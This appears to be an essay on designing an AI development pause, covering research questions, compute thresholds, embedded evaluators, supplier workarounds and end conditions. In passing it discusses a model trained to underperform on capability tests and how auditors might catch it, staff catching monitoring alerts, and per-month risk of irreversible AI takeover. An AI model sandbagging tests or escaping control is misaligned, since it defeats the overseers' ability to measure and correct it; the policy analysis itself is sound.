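An AI pause should have its question, budget and staff in place before it starts, because time spent hiring afterwards adds delay but no learning. Britain's ecologists had a question that fieldwork could answer, and they calculated how many fields they needed. The American virus review started from a general request for advice, and well into the pause its contractor found that hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory staff make mistakes. New York's legislature asked for a report on twelve topics but provided no money.

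Human error would be a good subject to study during an AI pause, since nobody measured it during the virus pause or the facial recognition bans. AI companies monitor their agents for suspicious behaviour, and people have to act on the alerts. Evaluators could stage incidents and count how many the staff catch. Suppose training may resume only if staff catch at least 95%. If they catch 97 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 99%, so the study wouldn't show whether they meet the threshold. If they catch 970 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 96% and 98%, which is above the threshold. Planners can calculate in advance how many incidents they need to stage.

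Researchers also need something to observe during a pause. The biologists who called the 1974 moratorium halted the kind of experiment that could have tested their fear, whereas Britain allowed the disputed crops to be grown in a few hundred half-fields. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small training run monitored by outsiders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ with approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also check that the permitted runs used only approved methods, so nobody could try a new way of training a safer model until the authorities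 had approved it.

### Scope, exemptions and suppliers

NIH eventually exempted ten of the 21 virus projects it had paused. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" also led some scientists to stop work that the government had not meant to stop. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" in Amodei's outline for a law would invite similar arguments about what is covered. Congress could limit these problems by specifying a threshold, giving the decision to someone other than the company, and publishing the number of exemptions.

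A numerical threshold is clearer, but it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep out equally capable models, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft treaty requires no monitoring below 10²². The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police.

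Companies could also get around a pause by having others do the restricted work. Austin's detectives could not run face searches, so an officer in a suburb ran them. An AI company whose chip use is limited could use a supplier in the same way. Lifland and colleagues describe how an outside firm might generate training data, or have a model attempt practice tasks and grade the results, and then send everything back. They propose making companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Austin's experience suggests that such a rule needs penalties and a record of the data companies receive, since strict wording alone did not stop the detectives. A company that expects a pause could also stockpile data beforehand, which neither promise would prevent.

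### Reporting incidents, and checking the reports

A duty to report is much more useful when someone other than the reporting party can see the records. San Francisco's yearly surveillance reports disclosed five forbidden requests, but the mandatory reports in New Orleans left out the private camera network. For the work in Wuhan, NIH depended on the grantee to say when a hybrid virus had exceeded the agency's limit.

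Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that AI companies disclose how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred. As with virus laboratories, the reports should include near misses. They should also state how much work the AI agents did, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

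One way to check is through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland and colleagues rank this near the top of their levels of access. It ranks above auditors who read only public information and those who can question the company or ask it to run tests, but below direct measurement of what the chips are doing, for example through network taps. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

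The delay at Anthropic would be a good first use of an on-site evaluator. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on stronger models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include several of the most senior people in capabilities, and that dozens of others had moved in recent months. Outsiders can't verify this, but an on-site evaluator could check what those employees now work on.

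Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to upset it. A law could give them a right of entry or give the job to officials instead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that using officials might be faster while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

### When the study is late or unclear

New York's report appeared 13 months after the earliest date on which schools could have resumed, and the law required them to wait for it. OpenAI has proposed a framework with the opposite default. It would require a federal evaluation before each release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had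 enough staff to keep up.

If a late evaluation prolongs the pause, the pause's supporters benefit from an evaluation that never finishes, and if lateness ends the pause, a company benefits from handing over records slowly. It would be better for the consequence to depend on who caused the delay. The pause would continue for as long as a company withheld what the evaluators had asked for, and would go to a fresh vote if the evaluators were late for reasons of their own.

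A pause also needs a default for unclear results. British ministers could approve one crop and oppose two because each had separate trial results. An AI pause could likewise end in stages, with slightly larger training runs resuming under observation while the biggest ones wait. Restarting everything at once carries a risk. Lifland and colleagues warn that chips kept off AI development during a long international pause could drive very rapid progress once it ended.

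### What current proposals would study, verify and end on

Two of the current proposals come from people inside AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of these companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. Amodei, who also signed, has since proposed a law with five principles, which Lotz lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

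The others come from outside. On 29 September 2026, civil society groups called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text, and the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* indicates how much support it had. The draft treaty is far more detailed.

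The AI Futures Project published four options for the United States in August. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. One of two longer-lasting rules would follow. The first would require companies to give at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research with published results. The second would allow them to use only models at least nine months old in AI research. The last option is a legal limit on the risk each company may run.

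| Proposal | What it would study | Who would verify it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement | Tools for slowing AI research | Not specified | Nothing to end, since it stops nothing |
| Draft treaty | Alignment, with no set programme in the main text | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse |
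| Civil society call | No set question; independent assessment of models | Regulators and independent assessors | Five conditions, mostly new rules |
| AI Futures options | Safety research of the companies' choosing; capability tests | Outside or government auditors inside the companies | For the first pause, readiness of the longer-lasting rules |
| Amodei's principles | The risks of each new frontier model | Agencies, outside testers, embedded evaluators | For each wait, 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |

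None of the five proposals sets a research question and a date for answering it. The AI Futures options come closest to providing resources for research, since a quarter of a frontier company's computing power is a very large amount. They require publication to discourage companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, but a company has little reason to include capabilities work in a programme whose results its competitors can read. Lifland and colleagues would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do no harm if companies misused all of it. They admit that companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models.

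Most of the civil society groups' conditions are rules, such as certification, liability for executives, and strict controls in critical sectors. Governments could meet these conditions without anyone learning more about how AI fails. The groups would also end the sale of frontier models, which would prevent much of the learning that comes from use. But they want companies to disclose failed tests, serious incidents and spending on safety, which would give outsiders information they now lack.

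Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company started training a frontier model or using one internally, which would create a regular record even when no work was paused. Agencies could block a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. He would keep existing liability, so a careless company could still be sued even if it complied with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports him on liability but considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate".

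### A date or a proof of safety

Some supporters of a pause want it to end on a fixed date, while others want it to last until someone shows that it is safe to continue.

An end date lets companies plan and keeps a temporary pause from becoming permanent through neglect. The virus projects that NIH suspended in 2025 had no end date and were still suspended 17 months later. Competition may also limit how long one country can pause. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted development, after which the United States would be under pressure to resume, regardless of what researchers had learned during the pause.

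The argument for ending a pause on proof of safety, rather than on a fixed date, is that nobody knows how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues write that five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. A fixed date also arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything, as it did in Baltimore and with California's limit on police body cameras. In AI, the proof would probably be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require one before each new stage of development.

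It is hard to decide what should count as proof. The draft treaty suggests "an established consensus" about alignment methods as one condition for lifting the restrictions, but a determined minority could prevent consensus for decades. Another suggested condition is a single AI project under global monitoring, which would at least give researchers a place to test their methods on stronger models.

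Washington State's rule for land-use moratoria, which allows renewal only after a public hearing and written findings, lies between the two. It puts the burden on whoever wants to prolong the moratorium, whereas New York put it on those who wanted to end it, since schools could not resume using the technology without the commissioner's approval. For AI, the choice should depend on how bad a mistaken restart would be. Washington's rule suits a pause to repair safeguards on a model that its developer can withdraw. If the next model might permanently escape human control, New York's rule is better.

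### Limits on computing power or on capabilities

People similarly disagree about what a pause should limit. A rule about computing power can take effect before anyone has built a dangerous model, whereas a rule about capabilities might apply too late, because a company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. Computing power is also easier to count, so an official who wanted to favour one company would find it harder to falsify a share of chips than to bias a judgement about risk.

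But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant cap on it provides most of the extra time early, while models are relatively weak, even though that time would be more valuable later. The cap also treats careful and reckless companies alike. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers an "if-then" rule. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and would push a company to move resources towards safety or new applications only if it crossed a threshold.

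A capabilities rule depends on accurate tests. A company could train its model to do badly on them, though Lifland and colleagues think auditors would probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared. Even an accurate test may come too late. NIH's tenfold limit in Wuhan replaced a disputed forecast with a measurement, but it could take effect only after the scientists had made the virus.

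Limiting the risk itself would be better still if anyone could measure it. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, limiting each of three companies to a risk of about 1% a month that AI takes over irreversibly. They acknowledge that this is enormous next to the American limit for aircraft, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. They assume the critical period would last 18 months at full speed, and three companies running at the limit for that long would create a combined risk of about 42%. If pacing lengthened the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow about 60%. Regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit as they slowed development, or set a limit for the whole period.

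They would introduce the simple rules first and the risk limit only once competent assessors existed. That order makes sense because, after three years of review, estimates of the risk from virus laboratories still differed by a factor of millions.

### Where AI differs from viruses and police searches

A detective can get round a ban by emailing a photograph, which leaves little trace, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-type chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit but only about a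 week to reach the lower one, so small secret experiments would remain possible. Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips because researchers can remember them and take them elsewhere.

AI companies would be harder to stop than the virologists were. Most of the affected virologists lived on grants, so NIH could halt their work by withholding money. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, and Lotz notes that Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. British ministers got seed companies to wait by offering them a trial of known length. The AI Futures options contain a similar bargain, in which companies would stop training new models but could keep selling their existing ones.

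The other difficulty is speed. The virus review took 19 months to produce advice, and the British trials reported almost four years after the moratorium began. The AI Futures forecasters' median dates for the full automation of software engineering run from 2027 to 2030, so a study on either schedule could easily arrive too late. AI experiments are much quicker than farm trials, though, because a researcher can run an agent through the same task a thousand times in a day instead of waiting for a harvest. Most of the delay would come from hiring evaluators, negotiating their access and arguing over thresholds, all of which can happen before a pause begins.

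The July signatories asked for this kind of preparation. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Lifland and colleagues would start with a trial in which companies reserve between 5% and 20% of their computing power for published safety research, partly to test whether auditors can enforce the rule.
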